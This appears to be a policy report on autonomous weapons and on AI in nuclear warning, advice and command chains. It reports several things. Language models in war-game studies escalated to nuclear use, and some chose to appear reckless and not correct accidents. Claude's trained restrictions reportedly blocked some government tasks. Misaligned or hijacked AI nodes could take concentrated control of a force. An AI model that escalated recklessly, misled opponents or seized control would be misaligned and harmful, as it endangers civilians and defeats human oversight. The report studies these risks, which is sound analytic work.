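An operator's power to veto an attack is useful only if there is time to use it. If the operator needs ten seconds to recognise a mistake and the weapon fires five seconds after classifying its target, the operator may prevent a second wrongful shot but not the first. Designers can build in a longer pause before firing, but a pause that gives the operator enough time to check an aircraft may be too long to stop a missile. The length of the pause should therefore depend on the type of target.

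Limits on area and duration reduce mistakes even if the software gets no better. The expected number of wrongful attacks is

(harmless lookalikes per square kilometre per hour) × area × hours × chance of misclassifying each one

Suppose a drone searches 100 square kilometres for six hours and meets lookalikes, such as tractors that resemble military vehicles, at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour. That makes 12 encounters. If the software mistakes 2% of them for targets, the drone will make 0.24 wrongful attacks per mission on average. Cutting the area to 25 square kilometres and the time to one hour lowers the figure to 0.01, but the drone then searches only one twenty-fourth as much and will miss many real targets.

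A ban on using these weapons against people means the software does not have to make the hardest judgements, such as whether a soldier is surrendering. The ban does not protect people inside the vehicles and buildings that the weapons may still attack.

Rules on self-deactivation can be exact, as they are for land mines. Under a protocol that governments agreed in 1996, no more than 10% of scattered anti-personnel mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup, usually a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. Jamming can't prevent a mine from deactivating when its battery runs down, because the process needs no signal.

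### When the link is lost

Designers must also choose what a remotely controlled weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. It can return, land, circle until the link comes back, finish an attack the operator has already approved, or look for new targets.

A weapon that stops when it receives no signal works like the bombers under positive control, which turned back unless they received a further order. An enemy can defeat such a weapon by jamming the signal. The more successful the jamming, the stronger the pressure to let the weapon continue without one, so a weapon that is under human control at the start of a war may be operating without it by the end.

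Letting software finish an attack on a target that the operator selected is a reasonable compromise. Drone makers in Ukraine have used this method. The operator marks a vehicle, and software steers the drone towards it over the last stretch, where jamming is often worst. The operator can no longer call off the attack if a child runs up to the vehicle, but the software does not choose the target. Letting the drone search for another target after losing the first is a much larger step, though it may need only a small change to the software.

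Holding fire is a good default for a drone searching for targets, because missing one rarely does much harm, but for a gun defending a ship it may mean losing the ship. A designer who wants crews to leave the default on should first look for other ways to protect them, such as decoys, armour or a second layer of defence. These make waiting less dangerous, as forces that can survive a first strike do for a nuclear power.

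### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American rules do not require a human to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may meet this requirement by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets.

The directive turns several of the design choices above into requirements:

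- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and switch its functions on and off.
- Designers must protect the weapon against tampering and cyber attack.
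- Military lawyers must review its legality.

An autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are two of the three each time. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the place of use requires a new review.

This senior review has large exceptions. It does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, or supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles, or uncrewed vehicles, against sudden or massed attacks by engaging objects rather than people. Much of Patriot's missile defence seems to fall under these exceptions, although the testing rules still apply. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", when a rushed mistake is most likely. The Pentagon must tell Congress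 about any waiver within 30 days under the 2026 defence act, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's summary.

The directive rejects reducing risk as far as possible "by never engaging targets". It calls for keeping unintended engagements to an acceptable level while the weapon still does its job, which is a weaker version of the always/never requirement. It does not set a number for that level.

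Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. The Arms Control Association criticises the revision for leaving "appropriate levels of human judgment" undefined, and Human Rights Watch (2023) calls it a missed opportunity to clear up old ambiguities. Some flexibility makes sense, because a single level would hardly suit both a Phalanx gun and a drone hunting for vehicles. But the Pentagon could define levels for each class of weapon, and without them an outsider cannot tell whether a design meets the requirement.

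It is also hard to tell how often officials have used the senior review. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed it. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked four years later, the Pentagon declined to discuss particular weapons.

### How American policy is changing

The Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09*, dates from 2012. According to its text, a 2017 amendment made only administrative changes. Horowitz described the 2023 revision as "not a major policy change".

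The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

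The memorandum calls for systems that are reliable and controllable, but it also directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid use. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians so that the ally would expel American forces.

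Other policies are already shifting towards speed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that would replace a human in the loop with a human on the loop. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true for now, because the doctrine's chapter is about the future.

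In September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the use of anti-drone weapons. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, officials who approve them must treat delay as an operational risk and give written reasons for any refusal. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* says services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An official who must justify every refusal, but need not justify approvals in the same way, has a reason to approve in doubtful cases, although people do die from delays when drones are attacking a base. The memo leaves the rules for firing the weapons unchanged.

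KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a 2026 GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems continuously after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten projects cannot represent more than 300, but a project leader should know who will watch for failures.

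Congress is considering limits of its own. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). The Pentagon plans to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts in Congress about the plan.

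### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A software supplier can also try to limit the use of its products in weapons. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, which could include autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 permits them.

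On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. The government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

Anthropic argued that AI models were not reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated people's rights. Its lawsuit accused the government of punishing it for its views on AI safety. The Justice Department said in a court filing that the restrictions could leave the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during operations. It said the designation was made because Anthropic refused contract terms, not because of its opinions. The Daily Record's *Federal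 judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) sets out both positions.

Courts have disagreed over the blacklisting of Anthropic. In March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked it, writing that if the Pentagon had real security concerns it "could just stop using Claude", as The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. The military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran at the time. On 27 August Lin ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company.

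On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under another law by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. The judges pointed out that restrictions Anthropic had trained into the model had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The dissenting judge thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic was weighing its options after the ruling.

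The two sides were defending different parts of the always/never requirement. Anthropic feared that a weapon would fire when it should not, and the Pentagon feared that it would not work when properly ordered. The Pentagon's worry is strongest if a model might unexpectedly refuse an order during a battle. It is much weaker for a published restriction, because a military that knows a product's limits in advance can buy another product for the forbidden tasks.

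A supplier's ban is also a crude safeguard. It can keep a model out of a whole class of weapons, but it cannot block mistaken shots while allowing justified ones, and it gives no protection if a competitor accepts the contract. A government that wants a lasting limit has to write it into its own rules. NSPM-11 instead requires that no company be able to disable or restrict an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many observers consider the memorandum's rule on ending contracts a response to the Anthropic dispute.

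### The UN talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of using this rule to prevent negotiations on a treaty. In the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, 166 states voted for a resolution on the subject in December 2024 and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

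UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, but on 21 November a five-day review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty, which 163 states had called for the month before.

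About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding instrument, and Russia's procedural objections caused some sessions to be cancelled, according to Banner and Backbone's *Banner Brief*.

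The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. Such rules would be hard to verify, for the same reason Schelling gave for alarm thresholds. Inspectors can count drones, but a software update could allow a drone that needed approval for each attack to attack without it. A treaty could still require records of each engagement, which investigators could examine after an accident, and it could give officers a clear reason to refuse to use a forbidden mode.

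### Evidence from combat

People still choose the targets for most AI-assisted weapons in current wars. Banner and Backbone cites reports that armies have used semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and that people still remotely control the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza. According to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have been used in a few places, but not widely.

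Attacks that a weapon carries out without human approval are difficult to confirm because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person approved its last attack. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that one had killed anybody in that mode.

People still make the older kind of mistake. In December 2024 the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship had far better computers than the Vincennes, but its crew had also been defending against real attacks.

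### Would machines fire less rashly than frightened soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could eventually behave better in battle than people. A robot does not fear death or want revenge, and it can wait until someone shoots at it before it fires back. It also need not misread new data because it expects an attack, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about one in ten reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

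The argument is right about fear. An army may well accept the loss of a robot at a checkpoint and order it to hold fire when it could not ask the same of a soldier. But that restraint depends on the rules the commander chooses, and another commander can give the same robot a very low threshold for firing. Removing fear also does not prevent errors such as the Patriot software's misclassification of the Tornado.

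Critics doubt that software can make the necessary judgements. Soldiers are not allowed to attack an enemy who is wounded or surrendering, and the Red Cross worries that a machine could not reliably recognise such an enemy. Human Rights Watch warns that nobody may be accountable when an attack goes wrong, and has argued that compassion restrains soldiers, just as fear can make them reckless. AI has improved very quickly, so objections based only on what software can't yet recognise may not last. The objection about accountability would remain even if software made fewer mistakes than people, as would a Red Cross legal adviser's view that algorithms should not make life-and-death decisions at all.

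A machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average may still be much more dangerous when it fails. Suppose soldiers wrongly fire in 2% of encounters with harmless vehicles and a machine does so in 1%. Over 1,000 encounters, the machine makes about 10 mistakes instead of 20. But soldiers' mistakes usually differ from one person to the next, while every copy of the machine has the same weakness. If it misclassifies a particular kind of bus, every unit with that software may fire on those buses until someone discovers the fault. An enemy who finds the weakness first can exploit it, and the risk grows when machines also command other machines.

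No published combat record yet compares machines with people on similar targets, so Arkin's claim remains a forecast. Armed forces could gain much of the advantage without letting machines fire on their own. Software could block a shot when the recorded data contradict the crew's reports, until someone deliberately overrides it. On the Vincennes, it could have warned Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. The check would take only moments, and a mistake would delay a shot rather than cause one, though even that delay could be too long against a missile five seconds away.

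## AI in nuclear warning and advice

Nuclear-armed states still have a human give the order to fire nuclear weapons, whereas a warship's gun may have to fire automatically because nobody has time to approve the shot. AI can still influence the person who gives the nuclear order. Software can estimate which signals come from missiles, combine reports from many sensors into one assessment, rank possible responses and predict what the enemy intends.

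American forces already use AI for some of this work. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the commander of US nuclear forces called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast amounts of data. But Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who have written about AI and nuclear stability, told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to other uses of AI, such as planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Both accounts can be right if AI mostly sorts data at nuclear headquarters and plays little part in launch procedures.

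### Telling missiles from everything else

Early-warning systems have long been partly automatic. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several ways machine learning could improve them. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the data that suggest a broken sensor. Such a program might have caught the random missile counts that a faulty chip produced in June 1980.

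Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that it would be "profoundly wrong" to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, because AI will greatly improve detection. He has a good case, since a tired officer doesn't have to judge a false track that software has correctly removed. Missile launches have also become harder to interpret since the Cold War, so a country's warnings might become less reliable if it refused better software.

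The main difficulty is that nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train and test their software on missile tests, space launches and simulations. A real attack may look different from these, and so may the next harmless object, as the Norwegian research rocket did in 1995. Software that removes false tracks can also remove real ones. If it discarded one real attack in a hundred, the sensor in the earlier examples would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%.

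The danger is greater if one program processes the data from satellites and radars, because a fault in it can make both report an attack even though they measure different things. In the earlier example, shared faults caused a false alarm from both sensors once a century. Suppose a new program cuts each sensor's false alarms from one a year to one in ten years, but raises the share that affects both sensors from 1% to 10%. False joint alarms still come once a century, and a joint alarm in quiet times still has only about an 8% chance of being real. Staff would see far fewer false alarms and would probably trust the system more, although false joint alarms, its most convincing errors, would be as frequent as before.

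Using a separate program for each type of sensor would reduce this risk but not eliminate it, because two developers may train their programs on the same records of missile tests.

### One picture from many sensors

Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that combines data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources, and finds connections that analysts might miss. This could strengthen the practice of checking a warning against a second sensor. Software could calculate when each radar should detect a missile on the reported course, and alert staff when a radar's failure to detect it becomes evidence against an attack. It could also compare every track with governments' advance notices of missile tests.

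A combined assessment can also create false confidence, because a single figure does not show which measurements went into it. In the earlier crisis example, one alarm raised the probability of an attack to 46%. Suppose software reports that figure, and an officer then mistakes the original alarm for separate confirmation. The officer multiplies the odds by about 8,700 again and concludes that an attack is more than 99.9% likely, although no sensor has measured anything new.

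Officers need to see which sensors contributed to an assessment, as well as the unprocessed data. Such data exposed the false alarm of November 1979 and helped Petrov recognise another in 1983. Errors in a combined display would be much harder to find if the display replaced the unprocessed data.

An enemy might also plant false data for the software to find. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director at the National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that scholars may have focused too much on this risk, given how little AI the nuclear system uses so far. McGuire added that AI can also help detect fakes.

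### Ranked options and predictions of intent

Vaddi suggests that in a nuclear war AI could show a president which targets no longer matter and which ones earlier strikes have destroyed, which people could hardly track minute by minute. AI might also identify a conventional weapon already in the area that could destroy a mobile missile launcher for which planners would otherwise reserve two or three nuclear weapons. Such advice could make a strike smaller or keep it from being nuclear.

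A ranked list of options can mislead by leaving some out. If the software compares only ways of striking, it will put the best strike at the top of the screen and will not show waiting at all. A list for a president should include waiting, asking the other government for an explanation and getting another sensor reading, each with its estimated drawbacks.

Tests of *language models*, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, suggest that fixed lists of options leave out some choices. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) let eight models reject every option in a sample of their scenarios. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about crisis escalation and 28 of 72 answers about other nuclear questions. They usually combined the listed options or attached a condition, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

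Predictions of the enemy's intent need the most caution because they set the prior probability of an attack. In the crisis example, a tenfold change in the prior moved the 46% down to 8% or up to 90%. Software that estimated intent from troop movements and speeches could therefore determine whether a president believed a radar warning. Nobody could test its estimates against past nuclear missile attacks, because there have been none. Agahi argues that AI may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the understanding of politics needed to judge whether the launch is a threat.

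### What leaders do with the minutes saved

Faster software gives a president longer to think only if the president uses the time it saves. In Blair's timetable for a Russian attack, the president hears the first briefing at minute 9 and must choose by about minute 17. If AI brought the briefing forward by two minutes, the president could spend two more minutes asking questions. The president could also think for no longer than before and decide at minute 15, when the radars might only just have confirmed the attack.

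In conventional war, armies have used much of the time saved by AI to strike faster. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that helps to find targets. In the war with Iran, it reportedly brought commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. In earlier use, twenty people with Maven matched a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff also means far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

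Agahi warns against relying on AI assessments without checking the underlying intelligence, citing the strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Bad intelligence can also mislead human planners, but they have less chance to catch it when they receive targets faster.

The comparison is loose, because a president facing a single nuclear warning has no queue of targets to work through. Still, a government that wants to use the saved minutes for checking should write that into its procedures. For example, the command centre could refuse to send a launch order based only on a warning until the last moment when the threatened missiles could still be launched before being hit.

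AI may also shorten the time a country can safely wait. McGuire doubts that the United States can count on hiding its missile submarines for even the next five to ten years, because AI is so good at finding weak signals in noise. Vaddi does not think submarines are close to losing their ability to hide. If McGuire is right, a country could lose much more by waiting, and a few extra minutes of warning would do little to make up for the days that hidden submarines now allow it to wait.

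### Language models in simulated crises

A language model could draft the assessments and options that a leader sees, so researchers have tested how these models behave in simulated crises. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play the leaders of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026) ran a longer and more detailed game in *AI Arms and Influence*. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached three of the higher levels on this scale.

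| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played a side only 14 times, counting games against itself twice, so the 7% is a single case and the 14% is two. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model chose an extreme move short of all-out war, and the game escalated it to all-out war. The game occasionally replaced moves with more aggressive ones to imitate accidents.

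Press reports have made the results sound worse than they were. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI at APEC* reported that AI models resorted to "nuclear blackmail or escalation" in 95% of simulated crises. Payne's 95% is the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which includes putting forces on alert. Still, most sides used tactical nuclear weapons, and none chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

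GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended war games and in all of those with a time limit. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference. But a warning of attack always comes with a deadline, and a model that seemed restrained in untimed tests might give very different advice when missiles appeared to be on their way.

The models predicted an opponent's moves fairly well while it kept behaving as before, but failed when its behaviour changed. In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns. Gemini predicted that it would make a conventional move on the next and last turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a large nuclear attack. A real enemy planning a surprise would also try to look normal until the last moment.

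Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, while its opponent saw an aggressive move. Some models reasoned that looking reckless might be useful, and did not try to clear up the mistake. Schelling's proposals for letting an innocent country prove its innocence work only if its government wants to be believed.

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, asked simpler questions on a much larger scale. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and put each version to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model.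 Every model chose to use it in less than 2% of answers.

All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff officer who wanted a particular recommendation could therefore ask again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, the chance of getting that answer at least once in five tries is 67%. Any staff that consults a model should keep all its answers and pass them on. Agreement between runs is only partly reassuring, because Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

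The models' answers also varied by country. They chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies, and the study has no correct answers to compare with.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a nuclear power whose opponent could not retaliate. When the strike would help but was not essential, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Another test, in which the country was already winning, kept the prompt in English and changed only the instruction about which language to reason in. The launch rate was 93% with English reasoning and 37% with Japanese. Five of the nine models launched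 in most runs whatever the language.

### What a simulated game can show

GPT-5.2 took part in all three 2026 studies. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs, chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers in Jensen and colleagues' study, and never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's game. Much of the difference comes from the studies' designs. Touchent presented the task as a board game in which launching guaranteed victory at no risk, partly because several models refuse to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. None of these percentages can be used to estimate how often AI would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis.

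Comparing language models with human players is complicated. Vaddi points out that some people like to use nuclear weapons in war games, and that some games require it because they are meant to study what happens afterwards. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios as the models. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) did compare the two in an earlier simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that language models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

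In the studies, the model either makes the decisions itself or gives a single recommendation. A real staff would give it secret data and special instructions, and would discuss its answer. None of the studies measures how often a model mistakes a false alarm for an attack, which matters most for a warning centre.

Simulations are much better at exposing a model's weaknesses than at establishing its reliability, because doing well in one simulation does not show that the model will do well elsewhere. If its advice changes when someone repeats the same question, translates it or adds a deadline, an armed force should not rely on that advice until someone has found out why.

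### Do people check the machine?

Human review of AI advice is a safeguard only if the reviewer notices the AI's errors. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the best informed. A brief introduction to AI could therefore do harm if it gave officers confidence without much understanding.

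In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft from its wings and tail. They could change their answer after receiving advice, which was sometimes wrong.

On the easier tasks, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. These are percentages of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. A single checker at the cadets' level would therefore still accept about one wrong recommendation in twelve.

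Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Rejecting correct advice that often would be alarming in a real attack, but the figure probably overstates distrust. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier tasks they did with AI advice, so they seem to include trials where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who kept a correct answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

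The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Giving weight to testing is sensible as long as the tests resemble the real task. A warning system can pass every test and still fail in an attack unlike any of them, and its good record would make officers slower to doubt it. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more errors of over-reliance with automation that is consistently accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies.

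The cadets were volunteers earning course credit, not officers working in a warning centre. The comparison group took the test three years earlier, and the experiment cannot show whether training or selection made the cadets more careful. It also did not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no warning, which is how they would miss an attack. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with sergeants, experienced officers and teams. Governments have meanwhile favoured training. By October 2024 nearly 60 countries had endorsed a declaration on military AI whose measures include teaching personnel enough about these systems to reduce automation bias.

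### What governments have promised

In 2021 McGuire suggested that the United States promise not to let AI make nuclear decisions, and Pentagon officials wondered why anyone would do that. In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government promised to keep people involved in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France adopted versions of this promise later that year.

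In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi both stated that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi calls this a win for diplomacy but not quite an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their accounts of a meeting. The statement is also narrower than the American promise, which covers both the decision and the information behind it.

According to Vaddi, Congress passed a defence authorisation act that encouraged the use of AI in supporting roles, such as combining sensor data, and required the Pentagon to make sure that this adds no risk to strategic forces. The act also referred to "positive human actions" in carrying out nuclear decisions. Vaddi thinks this would require a human decision from the president and from any commander to whom the president had delegated authority.

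Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now promised human control in some form, according to Jensen and colleagues. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India repeated the principle at the United Nations on 19 October 2026. But no nuclear-armed state supported the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems, according to Pravda.Ru. These states objected that its vague wording might restrict military development.

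The same outlet, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that American, Chinese and Russian officials discussed human control around their leaders' summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. The summit's declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* adds that the three leaders pledged to cooperate more closely on AI. No published account mentions a new commitment on AI in nuclear command.

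### Protecting the information behind the decision

A president could keep all these promises and still start a war because of a software error. Suppose he will fire only if an attack is more than 50% likely, and a program reports 90% when a sound calculation would give 8%. If he then orders a launch, a human has made the decision, as promised. The American wording on "informing" decisions is better, but an officer who sees only the program's output might satisfy it too.

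The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Pravda.Ru describes another 2026 proposal, which would physically separate launch systems from networks that run analytical AI. Data would reach command centres only through one-way links watched by human operators, and a launch would need two mechanical keys.

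This plan would work well against software that tried to send a launch order itself or tamper with the weapons. It would protect much less against bad advice, because a one-way link would still carry a false assessment in the permitted direction. The operators could stop it only if they had another way to judge whether it was true.

Rules that protect the information would have to be more specific:

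- Warning officers can always see unprocessed data from at least two kinds of sensor.
- No single program processes the data from both.
- Every assessment lists the sensors behind it and keeps predictions of intent separate from measurements.
- Every list of options includes waiting.
- Staff keep all of a model's answers, including those they did not use.

Such rules cost money and slow decisions somewhat, and an enemy could still blind a sensor. International agreements on them would be hard to verify, since satellite images cannot show what software a command centre runs. But a country can adopt the rules without an agreement, and has good reason to, because they protect it from acting on its own false alarms.

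## Chains of command made of machines

Software that only gives advice still depends on people to carry out the orders. When software also passes on the orders and operates the weapons, nobody between the commander and the target can object.

Soldiers must obey orders but keep some room for judgement. They can point out that an order does not fit what they see, carry out a reckless one slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. Such judgement stopped the mistaken Soviet combat alert of the mid-1970s. Torges (2026) argues in *Single points of failure in military AI command* that armed forces will lose this protection as they automate.

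### How control gathers in a few places

Torges describes an armed force as a network of *nodes*, which are people or machines that receive orders. Most nodes also break their orders into smaller ones and pass those on, so "Take and hold this island" becomes many instructions to steer a ship or fire at a target. Thousands of people can act together because nearly everyone obeys. But if an enemy or a plotter gains control of one commander, the people below can still refuse to obey.

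Automation is removing the people who could question an order, starting at the bottom of the chain of command. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of drones that take the place of piloted aircraft. A lead drone could then divide up the task, so that a person only tells it to suppress the air defences in some area. In principle, machines could take over each higher level until one person commands an entirely automatic force.

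The risk grows long before that point, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of the force. An outside attacker might hack one of these nodes, or an insider, such as a general planning a coup, may already control one. A node could also make a catastrophic mistake, or be a *misaligned* AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend.

Torges expects governments to drift towards concentrated control because machines do not tire, and because a country whose enemy automates may feel it has to do the same. Military reorganisation could add to this pressure. In an article listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, David Petraeus, a retired general, and Curtis Buzzard call for a new American command with broad authority to integrate autonomous weapons. Such a command would make it easier to put every drone under one person, though it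 need not do so.

### Ten subordinates and ten copies

Suppose a general gives an illegal order to ten units, and each unit's human commander has a 90% chance of complying. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten comply is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Now suppose that ten copies of one AI model replace them, each as likely to comply as the person it replaced, and that all the copies receive the same order and information. They all make the same decision, so the chance that all ten comply is 90%, more than twice as high as with the human commanders.

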